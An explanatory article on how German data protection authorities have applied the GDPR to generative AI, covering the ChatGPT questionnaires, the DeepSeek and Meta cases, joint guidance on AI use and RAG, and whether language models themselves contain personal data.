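# German data protection authorities and generative AI

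## Who are the German authorities, and what have they done about ChatGPT and other chatbots?

Germany's data protection authorities are independent public bodies that enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU data protection law that took effect in 2018. Since 2023 they have applied it to generative AI, software that produces text, images or sound on request. A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a statistical model that developers train on large amounts of text, much of it from the internet. Some of that text contains information about real people, and users enter more about themselves and others.

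Under the GDPR, personal data is information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. The organisation that decides why and how to process the data is called the controller. It needs one of the legal bases in the regulation, such as the person's consent or a legitimate interest that the person's own interests do not outweigh. It must also tell people what it does with their data, keep the data accurate, and give people access to it, correct it or erase it on request.

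The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and in April 2023 German authorities sent it a joint questionnaire. In 2025 the authorities in Berlin and Hamburg took up cases against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek and against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram.

### Who supervises whom

Germany divides data protection supervision between federal and state authorities. The Federal Commissioner (BfDI) mainly supervises federal public bodies. Each of the sixteen states has its own authority, and Bavaria has two, one for public bodies and one for private ones. The states generally supervise companies, which is why state authorities in Wiesbaden, Mainz and Kiel sent the questions to OpenAI. State governments cannot direct these authorities. In *ChatGPT und Datenschutz*, Stirböck (2024), a Free Democrat in the Hessian parliament, asked the state government how it rated OpenAI's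 answers. The interior minister replied that the state commissioner alone monitors companies and imposes sanctions, and takes no instructions from ministers.

The federal and state authorities agree on common positions in the Data Protection Conference (Datenschutzkonferenz, DSK). It decides by majority under its own rules of procedure, which its members treat as binding. According to the Rhineland-Palatinate commissioner's annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht zum Datenschutz 2024* (LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz, 2025), a federal bill of February 2024 would have written the conference into law, but it lapsed when the governing coalition broke up. The conference also wants a permanent office, which it did not have at the time.

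Under Article 58 of the GDPR, an authority can demand information, inspect premises, issue reprimands, order a controller to change its processing or erase data, and ban the processing. It can also fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Typical fines are far smaller. In 2024 the Hessian commissioner imposed 47 fines totalling €544,986, a record for the office, according to HBDI's *Dreiundfünfzigster Tätigkeitsbericht zum Datenschutz und Siebter Tätigkeitsbericht zur Informationsfreiheit* (2025).

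An authority that finds an infringement does not always have to use these powers. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2024 that an authority must take a corrective measure only where it is appropriate, necessary and proportionate. The case was against the Hessian commissioner. An employee of a savings bank had repeatedly looked up a customer's data without permission, and the customer wanted the commissioner to fine the bank.

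Under the one-stop shop, a company with its main establishment in an EU country normally answers to a single lead authority, that country's own, for its cross-border processing. OpenAI could not use this arrangement in 2023 because its only seat was in the United States. The GDPR still applied because the company offered its service to people in the Union. The Hessian commissioner's *Zweiundfünfzigster Tätigkeitsbericht zum Datenschutz und Sechster Tätigkeitsbericht zur Informationsfreiheit* (HBDI, 2024) explains that every data protection authority in Europe was therefore equally competent to examine ChatGPT. Each German state authority could therefore put its own questions to the company.

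### The letters to OpenAI

On 20 March 2023 ChatGPT leaked users' conversations and subscribers' payment details, according to a written question to the government from members of the Bundestag, the federal parliament. The Italian authority, the Garante, was the first to act. At the end of the month it temporarily prohibited OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It also objected that OpenAI had not made clear which user data it collected and how much. OpenAI made changes, and the service was back online in Italy before the end of April, according to a question printed by the Bundestag (2023).

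German authorities began by asking questions. Hesse opened its inquiry on 13 April, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. A day later, Thuringia's commissioner noted in TLfDI's *ChatGPT* (2023) that state authorities were responsible for the matter in Germany.

Dieter Kugelmann, the Rhineland-Palatinate commissioner, coordinated the work as head of an AI task force that the authorities had set up in 2019. The task force drafted a model letter that most state commissioners planned to send in their own names. Kugelmann told the newspaper Tagesspiegel that ChatGPT would face a ban if it had no legal basis for using personal data, as reported in The Decoder's *ChatGPT*. But he called the Italian order "risky and on shaky ground from a purely legal point of view". He thought the larger problem was that companies were rolling out AI widely with no legal basis.

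Hesse announced its letter on 19 April, and Rhineland-Palatinate wrote on 20 April. Schleswig-Holstein published the questionnaire after a freedom of information request. The state's commissioner, Marit Hansen, told the news agency AFP that the authorities expected answers by 11 June, according to The Journal's *Germany launches data protection inquiry over ChatGPT*.

OpenAI replied at the end of June. In LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz's *Tätigkeitsbericht zum Datenschutz 2023* (2024), Kugelmann described the reply as cooperative and extensive but still saw a need for more specific questions. The task force coordinated a second round of requests in October. Hesse announced its request on the 24th and Rhineland-Palatinate on the 26th. The Rhineland-Palatinate list had 79 questions, according to IAPP's *German state DPA issues questionnaire to OpenAI* (2023), a notice from an association of privacy professionals.

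### What they asked, and why it was hard to answer

The first questionnaire covered the collection of data from public sources, its use in training, its storage, and the handling of what users type in. DataGuidance's *Schleswig-Holstein*, a legal news notice, lists storage periods, data security, transfers outside the EU and use by other companies among the questionnaire's subjects. Six subjects concerned the basic workings of a language model.

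**Legal basis.** OpenAI had no contact with most of the people whose data it had collected, so it could hardly have asked for their consent. A contract can cover registered users at most. That left legitimate interest, under which a company must show that it needs the data and that the interests of the people concerned do not prevail. Legitimate interest is not enough for especially sensitive data, such as information on health, religion or sexual orientation. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing such data unless a specific exception applies, for instance because the person has manifestly made the information public. Software that collects web pages in bulk cannot easily tell whether an account of an illness was posted by the patient or by a neighbour. In October, Rhineland-Palatinate's data protection authority concentrated on this category of data. It also asked whether OpenAI properly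 recognises personal data during training and use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Rheinland-Palatinate DPA second request to OpenAI on ChatGPT's personal data processing*.

**Sources of the training data.** "We have to know where the data comes from," Kugelmann said. This is difficult partly because of scale. HBDI considers it almost impossible to train a large language model without including information about very many people. A developer can name the collections of text it used and still not know who appears in them. A finished model can also run without its training data, and a company that no longer holds the data cannot reliably say whose details were in it.

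**Accuracy.** A language model calculates which word is likely to come next. The Hessian data protection commissioner (HBDI) gives the example of a text on classical music. After "Ludwig", the model calculates that "van" is extremely probable, and then "Beethoven", although the full name is not stored anywhere as a database entry. The same procedure can attach a wrong date of birth or an invented crime to a real name, and the fluent prose makes such errors hard for a user to notice. The commissioner's office tested this on its readers by having ChatGPT write a paragraph of its annual report, on the data protection questions that the use of AI raises, and revealing this only at the end of the chapter. The paragraph included statements about the office's work that year. ChatGPT had no details of that work, but the statements were general enough to be largely true.

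Hansen wanted to know whether OpenAI told people about their rights of access, correction and erasure, and how they could use them. In an ordinary database, an employee can look up a record and change or delete it, but training a model adjusts billions of numerical parameters, and each piece of text affects many of them. HBDI wrote in 2024 that developers could in all likelihood not fully undo the effects of particular training data, and a year later that there was still no reliable way to do so with reasonable effort. The office suggested steering the model's output so that it no longer reproduces unlawful content. This would stop the model from repeating a false claim about someone, but it would not remove the data from the model. The German authorities also disagree about whether the model contains personal data in the first place.

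**Children.** Hesse's authority asked OpenAI which age limit applied to ChatGPT, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Hessian Data Protection Authority order requesting OpenAI ChatGPT's information*, and LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz asked how the company protected children's data. A provider cannot tell a user's age from a typed question, and checking identity documents means collecting more personal data. Chatbots that pose as companions add to the problem, and Schleswig-Holstein's authority, the ULD, tested some of them. Its *Tätigkeitsbericht 2024* (2024) describes one that presented itself as a friend who was "always there" for the tester, asked about the tester's daily routine and requested photographs. The authority regarded such services mainly as an attempt to collect data about users, and advised parents and schools to pay closer attention.

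**Impact assessment.** Before a controller starts processing that is likely to put people at high risk, Article 35 requires it to describe the processing, assess the risks and set out its safeguards. Hansen asked whether OpenAI had done so. A general tool is harder to assess than an employer's cameras, where the employer knows in advance where they will hang and who they will film. People use OpenAI's tool for everything from medical worries to job applications, and other companies were building it into their own products. HBDI noted that, depending on the case, responsibility could lie with the developer, the company offering a service on top of the model, the user, or several of them jointly.

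### The move to Ireland and the European task force

On 15 February 2024 OpenAI gained an establishment in Ireland that brought it under the one-stop shop, with the Irish Data Protection Commission as lead authority for its cross-border processing. The German authorities can object to an Irish draft decision, and if the authorities cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which all the national authorities sit, decides. The German authorities could still examine what OpenAI had done before 15 February 2024.

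The outcome of the German questionnaires is much less clear than their origin. HBDI recorded the Hessian inquiry as unfinished at the end of 2023 and wrote that some features of ChatGPT called for further critical questions. The AI chapter in the office's report for 2024 announced no decision about OpenAI. It discussed language models in general and the difficulty of giving people access to their data or correcting it. The German authorities had also issued joint guidance in May 2024 for organisations that use AI. The lack of an announced order is weak evidence that the authorities were satisfied, since they have discretion not to issue one.

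The fullest joint assessment came from the EDPB. It formed a ChatGPT task force in April 2023, with Kugelmann among the members, to keep the national inquiries consistent. The EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024), adopted on 23 May, set out the authorities' preliminary views and left each national inquiry free to reach its own result.

OpenAI relied on legitimate interest as the legal basis for using its training data. The authorities described the test for this basis but neither accepted nor rejected OpenAI's claim. They considered that safeguards could tip the balance in a company's favour, for example if it did not collect data from certain sources, or deleted or anonymised personal data before training. The privacy researcher Luiza Jarovsky found this evasive. In her view, quoted in *EU ChatGPT Taskforce*, the board had to either explain why legitimate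 interest works differently for AI companies that scrape the web or hold them to the ordinary rules. Her criticism is partly fair, since companies were already training models on such data and the report left unclear whether they were allowed to continue.

The task force was firmer on accuracy. It found that OpenAI's warnings help users avoid misreading the output but are "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024). A company must tell users expressly that the text may be biased or made up, and it remains responsible for accuracy even then. The task force also noted that OpenAI pointed people towards erasure when it could not correct a mistake for technical reasons. GRIP's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* concluded that people could apparently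 stop the chatbot from repeating a false statement about them but could not get it corrected. Correction and erasure are separate rights under the GDPR, and a person who wants a chatbot to give their correct date of birth gains little from erasure alone.

In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, and the company said it would appeal. In the same month the EDPB adopted an opinion on AI models that answered four legal questions from the Irish authority. The German authorities discussed the drafts intensively in the DSK and, according to HBDI, voted for the final text only after changes. They now influence the treatment of companies with European headquarters in Dublin mostly by commenting on drafts written by others.

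### DeepSeek and Meta

Like OpenAI two years earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had no establishment in the EU, so any European authority could act. Berlin's commissioner, Meike Kamp, objected to the transfer of German users' data to China. The European Commission has not recognised China's data protection as adequate, so companies that send personal data there must provide their own safeguards. Kamp concluded that DeepSeek had not shown convincingly that the data had protection equivalent to the EU's, and pointed to Chinese authorities' extensive access to companies' data.

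In May 2025 Kamp asked DeepSeek to stop the transfers, meet the legal conditions for them or withdraw its apps from the German app stores. The company did not comply. A fine is of limited use against a company with no offices or staff in the EU, and on 27 June 2025 Kamp instead reported the apps to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The law requires platforms to examine such reports and decide what to do about them. Authorities can enforce European law against Apple and Google, but the report left the decision on the apps to these two private companies.

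Meta has its European headquarters in Dublin, so the Irish authority is its lead authority. In April 2025 Meta announced that from 27 May it would train its AI on the public posts of adult users in the EU, unless they objected. The Irish authority did not stop the plan. Hamburg's commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, had doubts about it and opened an urgency procedure. Article 66 of the GDPR allows an authority other than the lead authority to order provisional measures on its own territory for up to three months if people's rights need urgent protection.

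A consumer association from North Rhine-Westphalia had meanwhile asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an injunction, which the court refused on 23 May 2025. After the summary examination usual in urgent cases, the judges held that Meta could rely on legitimate interest. In their view, Meta had no equally effective and milder way to train its models, and it had reduced the intrusion by choosing to use only posts that were already public and by letting users object or make their posts private. The association had argued that many people would not expect their old posts to be used this way, and that some posts contained sensitive data about third parties who could not object.

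Fuchs dropped the urgency procedure on 27 May, the day the training was due to start. He no longer thought an isolated German order was the right instrument, given the Cologne ruling and the European authorities' plan to evaluate Meta's approach together.

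## What do the authorities require of organisations that use generative AI?

The Irish authority leads the cross-border cases against OpenAI and Meta, but a German company, school or town hall that uses a chatbot generally answers to the authority in its own state. The German authorities' joint guidance for such organisations is the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Datenschutz* (2024), dated 6 May. It deals mainly with large language models and largely leaves out their development and training. It still matters to developers and providers, because customers who follow it will prefer some products to others. Its three parts cover choosing, introducing and using an AI application.

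### Choosing an application

An organisation should first decide what it will use the application for. Article 5 of the GDPR allows controllers to collect personal data only for specified purposes, and without a fixed purpose nobody can check whether the data is necessary. A public body must also stay within its statutory tasks. Some purposes are unlawful, such as social scoring (rating people by their behaviour), which the EU's AI Act of 2024 prohibits.

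A few uses fall outside data protection law because they involve no personal data at any point. The Datenschutzkonferenz gives the example of a state geological office that has AI reassess old maps of mineral deposits in areas without housing. It says developers who have a chatbot look for errors in code have to check whether the model contains personal data, even if the code doesn't.

In all other cases, Article 6 requires a legal basis for every step that involves personal data. Typing a customer's details into a chatbot is one step, and sending them to the provider may be another.

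Under Article 22, only people may take decisions that have legal effects for someone, with a few exceptions such as explicit consent. An employer breaks this rule if its software evaluates job applications and sends out interview invitations by itself. The employer still breaks it if a manager merely signs off the software's proposals. The conference wants the person in charge to have real freedom to decide, and employers must not let understaffing or time pressure turn the review into a formality. German administrative law allows public authorities to fully automate a decision only where a statute expressly provides for it and the authority has no discretion.

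The conference prefers closed systems to open ones. In a closed system, the data stays in a sealed-off technical environment, only a limited group has access, and the provider does not train its models on the inputs. An open system typically runs in the provider's cloud and is available to anyone on the internet. What users type leaves their organisation, and some systems may use it to answer other people's questions. This makes it harder to keep the data confidential and to limit its use to the original purpose, as Article 5 requires. The data also often leaves the EU.

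Before signing a contract, the organisation should find out whether the provider trains on inputs and outputs and whether customers can refuse. If customers cannot refuse, the training is a separate purpose and needs its own legal basis.

### Introducing and using it

The Datenschutzkonferenz assumes that staff in many companies and public offices already use AI without permission. It therefore advises employers to issue written instructions, with examples of permitted and forbidden uses, and to consider involving the works council.

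Employers should also provide accounts and devices. If employees use private accounts, the provider can build profiles of them. Unless the application runs on the employer's own servers, the account should not carry an employee's name and should be registered with a role-based email address. If the provider asks for a mobile number, the employer should supply the phone. Article 25 requires privacy-friendly default settings, so the employer can switch off training on inputs and the storage of past prompts before anyone starts work.

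Before it processes any personal data, the organisation must check whether the risks call for an impact assessment under Article 35. The conference expects that many AI applications will need one.

When using the application, staff must pay attention to both what they enter and what it produces. A request for a haiku about data protection produces no personal data, but a football coach who asks for the best line-up receives data about players. Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate, so someone must check such output before the organisation uses it further. Even accurate output can be discriminatory. If an application favours men because of a company's past appointments, and the company acts on this, the company violates German equal treatment law and its use of the applicants' gender data is also unlawful.

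### Which legal basis to choose

The conference refers readers to a paper by the Baden-Württemberg state commissioner's office for details on legal bases. The current version, LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Rechtsgrundlagen im Datenschutz beim Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2024), dated 17 October, distinguishes five phases: collecting training data, training, providing the system, using it and using its results. A legal basis for one phase does not automatically cover the next, and the provider and the user each need one for their own part.

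Consent is often a poor legal basis. People can withdraw it at any time, and the controller must then usually delete their data. This may take disproportionate effort if a model has already been trained on it. Consent must also be informed, but even specialists cannot always understand how a complex system processes data.

A contract justifies only the data processing that is objectively indispensable to it. The office gives the example of someone who orders a speech generator that imitates their voice. The developer may need the recordings to build the generator, but the contract does not cover using them to improve the developer's underlying model, which would be merely useful. A contract between a company and a chatbot provider also cannot justify entering a third person's name.

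The office considers legitimate interest an especially suitable legal basis for most AI processing by private companies. The interest may be purely commercial, but it does not justify using personal data if anonymised data would serve the purpose as well. The company has to weigh its interest against those of the people whose data it processes, taking into account their reasonable expectations, the sensitivity of the data and its own safeguards. Children deserve particular protection. The office concedes that this legal basis offers only limited certainty, because the result depends on the individual case.

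Public bodies cannot rely on legitimate interest for their official tasks and need a basis in legislation. Baden-Württemberg's data protection act has a general clause that can provide this basis, but the state's data protection office accepts it only for minor intrusions. Processing that nobody can fully explain may be too serious an intrusion for that reason alone, and lower costs alone do not make processing necessary. Schools in the state may use AI to support a pupil's individual learning, but they may not use it to award marks or train it on pupils' data.

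### A job reference from a chatbot

One of the conference's examples shows how these rules work together. An employer asks a chatbot to draft a reference in the "satisfactory" range for a customer adviser at "Autohaus X", a car dealership. German employers traditionally express such grades in set phrases. Suppose the chatbot runs in an external provider's cloud.

The prompt contains no name, but the Datenschutzkonferenz considers that it may still be personal data if someone can tell which company sent it and when. If only one customer adviser left the dealership that month, colleagues and customers would know who it was, and the prompt shows that the employer rated this person's work as middling. The provider can see the account and the time of the request but may not know who left. The prompt may still be personal data in that case because, as LfDI Baden-Württemberg points out, no single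 organisation has to hold all the information needed to identify a person.

The dealership is the controller because it decides to write the reference and to use a chatbot for it. The provider is normally its processor, meaning that it handles the data for the dealership and on its instructions, and Article 28 requires a contract between them. If the provider also uses the prompt to improve its product, LfDI Baden-Württemberg considers it more than a processor because it is pursuing its own purposes. The dealership would then be passing employee data to another company for that company's benefit, which is much harder to justify.

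The dealership also needs a legal basis. The German provision on employee data that used to cover such cases no longer applies after a March 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, so private employers usually rely on the employment contract under Article 6. The processing must be suitable, necessary and proportionate, and there must be no reasonable alternative that works about as well and protects the employee better. The dealership might not meet this last condition, since the manager could write the reference from an ordinary template. Consent is also a doubtful basis, because employees depend on their employer and may not feel free to refuse.

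Before the first prompt, the dealership would therefore have to:

- record the purpose and the legal basis;
- sign the contract with the provider and exclude training on its inputs;
- check whether data leaves the EU;
- assess the risks and, if they are high, carry out an impact assessment;
- set up a work account without an employee's name;
- inform employees about the use of their data.

The manager should choose the grade. If the dealership instead uploaded the personnel file and let the chatbot choose the grade, Article 22 could apply. The file might also contain sick notes, which are health data and fall under the stricter rules of Article 9. The manager has to check the draft for invented achievements and discriminatory wording. Adding the adviser's name is a further processing step that the legal basis must also cover.

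This is a lot of preparation for a one-page letter, but most of it is needed only once. A dealership that has settled these points for references can apply much of the work to other uses.

### The guidance of 2025 and connected documents

In June 2025 the conference published guidance on technical and organisational measures, this time for developers. It had issued a position paper on the same subject in 2019. The new guidance recommends measures for each phase of an AI system, from design and development to introduction and operation. Buyers can use it to draw up questions for a provider.

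The Datenschutzkonferenz's *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025) followed four months later. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system looks up passages in selected documents and gives them to the language model along with the user's question. A company can use RAG to let a chatbot answer from the company's own files without training the model on them.

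Before anyone asks a question, the company cleans its documents, for example by removing page numbers and headers, and divides them into short passages called chunks. An embedding model converts each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. The system stores the vectors and the chunks in a database.

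When a user enters a question, the same embedding model turns it into a vector. A search component, the retriever, finds the chunks whose vectors are closest. It can therefore match a question about who stands in for the head of accounts to a passage about her deputy, even if the two share hardly any words. The system adds the retrieved chunks to the question, and the language model answers from the extended prompt. Ideally the model takes all its facts from the documents and supplies only the wording, but this does not always work.

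RAG lowers several risks. Answers become more reliable if the documents are correct and up to date, and the system can show which passages it used. If a document contains an error about someone, the company can correct or delete the entry in the documents and the database, which is far harder in a trained model. The company can also restrict access so that only the personnel department can search personnel files, but a language model has no such controls for what it learned in training. Because the documents supply many of the facts, a smaller model may be enough, and the company may be able to run it on its own servers.

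Adding a document search does not change the language model itself, so if the developer trained the model unlawfully, that problem remains. Nobody can readily explain how the model arrives at a particular answer, and the conference considers the problem of upholding the rights of people whose data it may contain largely unsolved. When a document contradicts what the model learned in training, the model may still answer based on its training. The retriever can also miss passages that belong together logically but differ in meaning, such as a rule and an exception many pages later.

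RAG also creates new risks. The database is another target for attackers, who might insert false documents or try to find out whose data it holds. The Datenschutzkonferenz also warns that the model may combine personal data from the documents with data from its training. This can breach the rule that data must be used only for its original purpose, and the combination may not be visible in the answer. Connecting a web search is a particular problem, because the company can rarely check whether the pages are accurate or whether it may lawfully use them.

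BayLfD's *Anbindung eines RAG-Subsystems an ein KI-System mit Sprachmodell*, a short information sheet from the Bavarian commissioner for public bodies, adds that vectors made from a text usually remain personal data if the text was, because a similarity search allows conclusions about its content. It also notes that Word and PDF files tend to carry their authors' names in the metadata, so even a document about road salt can bring personal data into the system.

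On balance, RAG is an improvement for a company that knows its documents well. The conference accepts RAG as a possible safeguard, but only case by case, when an authority weighs a company's legitimate interest against the interests of the people concerned.

### Guides for public offices in 2026

More recent guides apply the same rules to particular users and tasks. *Datenschutz bei KI-Projekten in der bayerischen Verwaltung* (Guttenberg, Kram and colleagues, 2026) was written for Bavarian public bodies on behalf of the state commissioner. It covers modest uses: summaries of long documents, suggested wording, handwriting recognition, and chatbots that give citizens a first answer. It urges offices to consider data protection before they buy, because adding it to a finished system is difficult and sometimes impossible, and the public money is then wasted.

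The Bavarian data protection commissioner (BayLfD) has added a series of short sheets called "AI in a nutshell". The first two cover RAG and translation tools, according to its newsletter *Privacy in Bavaria* of 6 May 2026. Its *KI-Systeme zur Schreibassistenz* covers writing assistants and includes sample prompts, such as a request to summarise minutes in four bullet points. Outside the state administration, Bavaria's regulator of private broadcasting (BLM) has published a leaflet, *Datenschutzrechtliche Anforderungen an den Einsatz von KI* (2026), which opens with much the same questions as the conference's 2024 guidance. The Federal Commissioner has written a guide for the federal administration, which the law firm Loschelder also recommends to companies in *Handreichung der BfDI* (2026).

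### Legal force and objections from business

None of this guidance legally binds companies or courts, and an authority that imposes a fine must base it on the GDPR itself. Courts can also disagree with the authorities, as the Cologne judges did when they accepted a legal basis for Meta's training that Hamburg's commissioner had doubted. The guidance matters mainly because the authorities that wrote it also carry out the inspections, so a company that departs from it should be ready to explain how else it complies with the GDPR. Following the guidance exactly does not guarantee compliance either, since the Datenschutzkonferenz describes it as a guide and not as a complete list of requirements.

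German business associations have long complained that data protection law leaves companies uncertain, and LfDI Baden-Württemberg partly agrees. The office revised its paper after comments from practitioners, including a detailed critique by a law firm, and expanded the part on legitimate interest. But it still declines to give a general verdict on language models and warns that the new version may soon be out of date, which is little help to a company about to sign a contract for several years. Industry has meanwhile written its own guidance. Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry, offers practical advice and examples to data protection officers, developers and managers in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Datenschutz* (2025).

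Companies also complain about differences between the states. Private companies are subject to the same GDPR everywhere, but the authorities sometimes interpret it differently, for example on personal data in language models. For public bodies, the law itself varies. For example, public employers in Baden-Württemberg can still use a state provision on employee data, although private employers can no longer use the main federal one. The authorities respond to these complaints by issuing joint guidance through the conference. The Stuttgart authority also runs an online navigator that shows where the various authorities' guides cover ten central requirements. This makes the guides easier to find but does not resolve the differences between them.

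Dependence on providers is harder to remedy. An organisation that buys a chatbot usually has no influence on how the developer trained the model, and it cannot assess the risks without information from the provider. The Datenschutzkonferenz acknowledges this and tells organisations to choose products whose providers supply the information. BayLfD advises public bodies to secure the provider's help by contract where they need it. A ministry may be able to negotiate such terms, but a car dealership will probably have to accept the standard ones. Article 28 gives it some support by requiring a processor to help the controller answer people's requests about their data.

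## Does a language model contain personal data?

Storing personal data counts as processing it, even if nobody looks at the data. So if a language model contains personal data, a company that downloads the model needs a legal basis just for storing it, and people can demand access to the data about them, or have it corrected or erased. If the model contains none, these duties begin only when someone enters personal data or a chatbot built on it produces some.

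The German dispute began with HmbBfDI's *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, a discussion paper that Hamburg's commissioner published on 15 July 2024. It separates the model from the AI system, the whole product with its interface, filters and connected databases, and puts forward three theses:

- Storing a language model is not processing under the GDPR, because the model contains no personal data. The GDPR still applies to personal data elsewhere in the system, above all in its output.
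- People can demand access, correction or erasure for the input and output of a system, but not for the model.
- Developers must comply with the GDPR when they train a model on personal data, but a breach at that stage does not make later use of the model unlawful.

Denmark's authority had taken a similar view in 2023. It compared a model to a statistical report, which contains conclusions drawn from personal data but not the data themselves. The Swiss data protection blog datenrecht.ch noted at the time that other authorities disagreed.

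### Tokens and what they add up to

Before training, software splits text into tokens, usually longer than a letter and shorter than a word, and turns each token into a number. In HmbBfDI's example, "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied") becomes "M", "ia", "Mü", "ller", "hat", "gel", "ogen" and a full stop. The same tokens appear in unrelated words, such as "gel" in "gelb" (yellow) and "Mü" in "Mühe" (effort).

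Like Beethoven's name in the Hessian example, "Mia Müller" is therefore not stored in the model. The model keeps only relations between tokens, such as that "ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he" does in certain contexts. HmbBfDI concludes that the model retains general patterns but loses the reference to particular people.

This is correct for single tokens, but text files also consist of characters that mean nothing on their own. The Swiss lawyer David Rosenthal makes a similar objection in VISCHER's *Language models with and without personal data* (2024). He compares a model to the image file of a scanned CV. The file contains only numbers for pixels, and a viewer program has to make them readable, but nobody would deny that the CV is in there. Rosenthal also asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for Donald Trump's date of birth through the programming interface, not ChatGPT, and it reliably gave 14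 June 1946. The question did not contain the date, so the model must have supplied it.

Models lose most of what they process in training. GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes, and OpenAI trained it on around 45 terabytes of data, roughly 128 times as much. According to VISCHER, a fact mainly survives if it occurs often in the training data, so the problem mostly concerns public figures and people who publish a lot. Rosenthal asked GPT-4o for the birthday of Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner. It always answered October 1987, but the day was the 3rd, the 9th or the 14th depending on how much randomness he allowed in the choice of words. The model apparently contained a month and year but no definite day. When he wrote "Maximilian" instead, it gave the 11th fairly consistently.

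### The comparison with encryption

Some critics of Hamburg's position compared the stored relations to an encrypted text, which is still there even though nobody can read it without the key. HmbBfDI replied that no key can restore a model's complete training data. It said the right key can restore the whole of an encrypted text because each element of the original corresponds to exactly one element of the coded version, and vice versa.

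A model cannot restore all of its training data, but the critics' argument does not require it to. The GDPR protects individual pieces of information, and if a model gives out one person's address, the loss of the other data hardly helps that person. Rosenthal applies the comparison only to the few facts the model retained from training, and he treats the prompt as the key to them.

### Does the content relate to a person?

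HmbBfDI's legal argument rests on the requirement that personal data relate to a person. The office reviewed the EU Court of Justice's rulings on IP addresses, examination answers, legal memos on residence permits, vehicle identification numbers and the character strings that record a user's consent to advertising. Each of these refers to a particular person or to something that belongs to one. In HmbBfDI's view, tokens and the relations between them do not have this function. If so, it would not matter how easily someone could identify a person from them.

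Rosenthal answers that the prompt can be the means of identification. The question about Trump's birthday picks out the relevant pattern in the model and links it to Trump, and the GDPR does not require a name or number in the data themselves. Whether a model contains personal data then depends on who uses it and for what. For the operator of a public chatbot, the model contains personal data about public figures, because the operator must expect questions about them. The same model contains no personal data for a company that only uses it to polish its own texts, since the company has no reason to ask such questions. Rosenthal thinks this is the case in many, if not most, applications. His approach would free most companies from the duties that Hamburg wanted to spare them, but it is harder to check, because an authority would have to establish which prompts a company's staff are likely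 to enter.

According to LfDI Baden-Württemberg, even if Hamburg is right about storage, a provider that releases a model must assess whether other people can use it to obtain information about identifiable persons. The provider is responsible only for prompts it can reasonably expect. The office distinguishes a simple "Who is [name]?" from a question that already gives the person's date and place of birth, town and the date of an alleged offence. It also mentions attacks that reveal whether someone's data was in the training set, or that reconstruct training data from what the model learned. If such attacks are possible and reasonably likely, the model itself may be personal data. The provider must repeat the assessment regularly because technology changes.

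### How much effort does extraction take?

The Court of Justice does not count means of identification that are illegal or take disproportionate time, money and labour. HmbBfDI argues that both exceptions may apply to extracting personal data from a model. Extraction usually takes a targeted attack, which is beyond the average user. The attacker must then compare the output with the original training data to rule out coincidence or invention, and developers rarely publish all of that data. Anyone who deliberately breaks through technical safeguards may also be committing a crime under German law.

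An experiment by Nasr and colleagues in 2023 seemed to contradict this, because their attack cost only about 200 dollars. HmbBfDI replied that this sum paid for 25 million queries, but not for the researchers' expertise, time and wages, or for comparing the results with nine terabytes of text.

The whole experiment did cost more than two hundred dollars, but the comparison with training data is needed to prove scientifically where an output came from. Someone who asks a chatbot about a neighbour and receives the right address does not need that proof. A simple question can also be enough to get such information, as the one about Trump's birthday was. HmbBfDI itself advised companies that run a model on their own servers to install filters against extraction, although it doubted that the extracted records would be personal data.

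In *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten* (2025), Pesch, a law professor in Erlangen, writes that researchers have extracted training data, including personal data, from all relevant pre-trained language models. Because researchers keep trying and succeeding, she considers it likely that at least some people can be identified from the models, and therefore classifies the models as personal data. She concedes that nobody can yet extract training data efficiently and systematically, or predict how much personal data could be extracted.

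The digital business association BVDW rates the risk as low. Its *Konsultation zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten in KI-Modellen* (2025) argues that the few documented cases almost all involve very common phrases or public figures, and that there is no real-world evidence of a relevant risk for private individuals. BVDW represents more than 600 companies with an interest in this result, but Rosenthal also found that rare facts mostly disappear in training. This does not show that models are anonymous, because public figures also have data protection rights.

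Good figures on how much language models memorise about private individuals would help answer this question. *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* (Bortnikov and Gosten 2026), by two members of the Federal Commissioner's staff, notes that many of the studies available in mid-2025 measured memorisation in general rather than memorisation of personal data.

### The European opinion of December 2024

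Authorities must assess case by case whether a language model contains personal data, according to Opinion 28/2024 of 17 December (EDPB, 2024). A model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Loschelder (2025) explains that models built to give out information about people in the training data clearly contain personal data. For other models, the developer must show that the likelihood of obtaining personal data through attacks or ordinary prompts is insignificant. Authorities look at the choice of sources, the training method, tests against attacks and the setting in which people will use the model.

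The opinion also covers models that someone trained unlawfully. HmbBfDI's *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025* summarises its three scenarios:

- **The same company trains and uses the model.** The authority weighs the interests involved and takes the company's safeguards into account.
- **Another company uses it.** The authority again weighs the interests and safeguards. This company must also show that it examined whether the model was lawful, including where the training data came from and whether an authority or court has found a breach.
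- **The developer anonymises the model before use.** The GDPR does not apply to the model, provided it stays anonymous throughout its use.

The HmbBfDI considers the required proof almost impossible to provide for large language models, given how little anyone can document about their training data. The German authorities had made a similar but less detailed demand in May 2024, when joint guidance from their Datenschutzkonferenz required users of AI to make sure that training faults do not affect their own processing.

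### One complaint under both views

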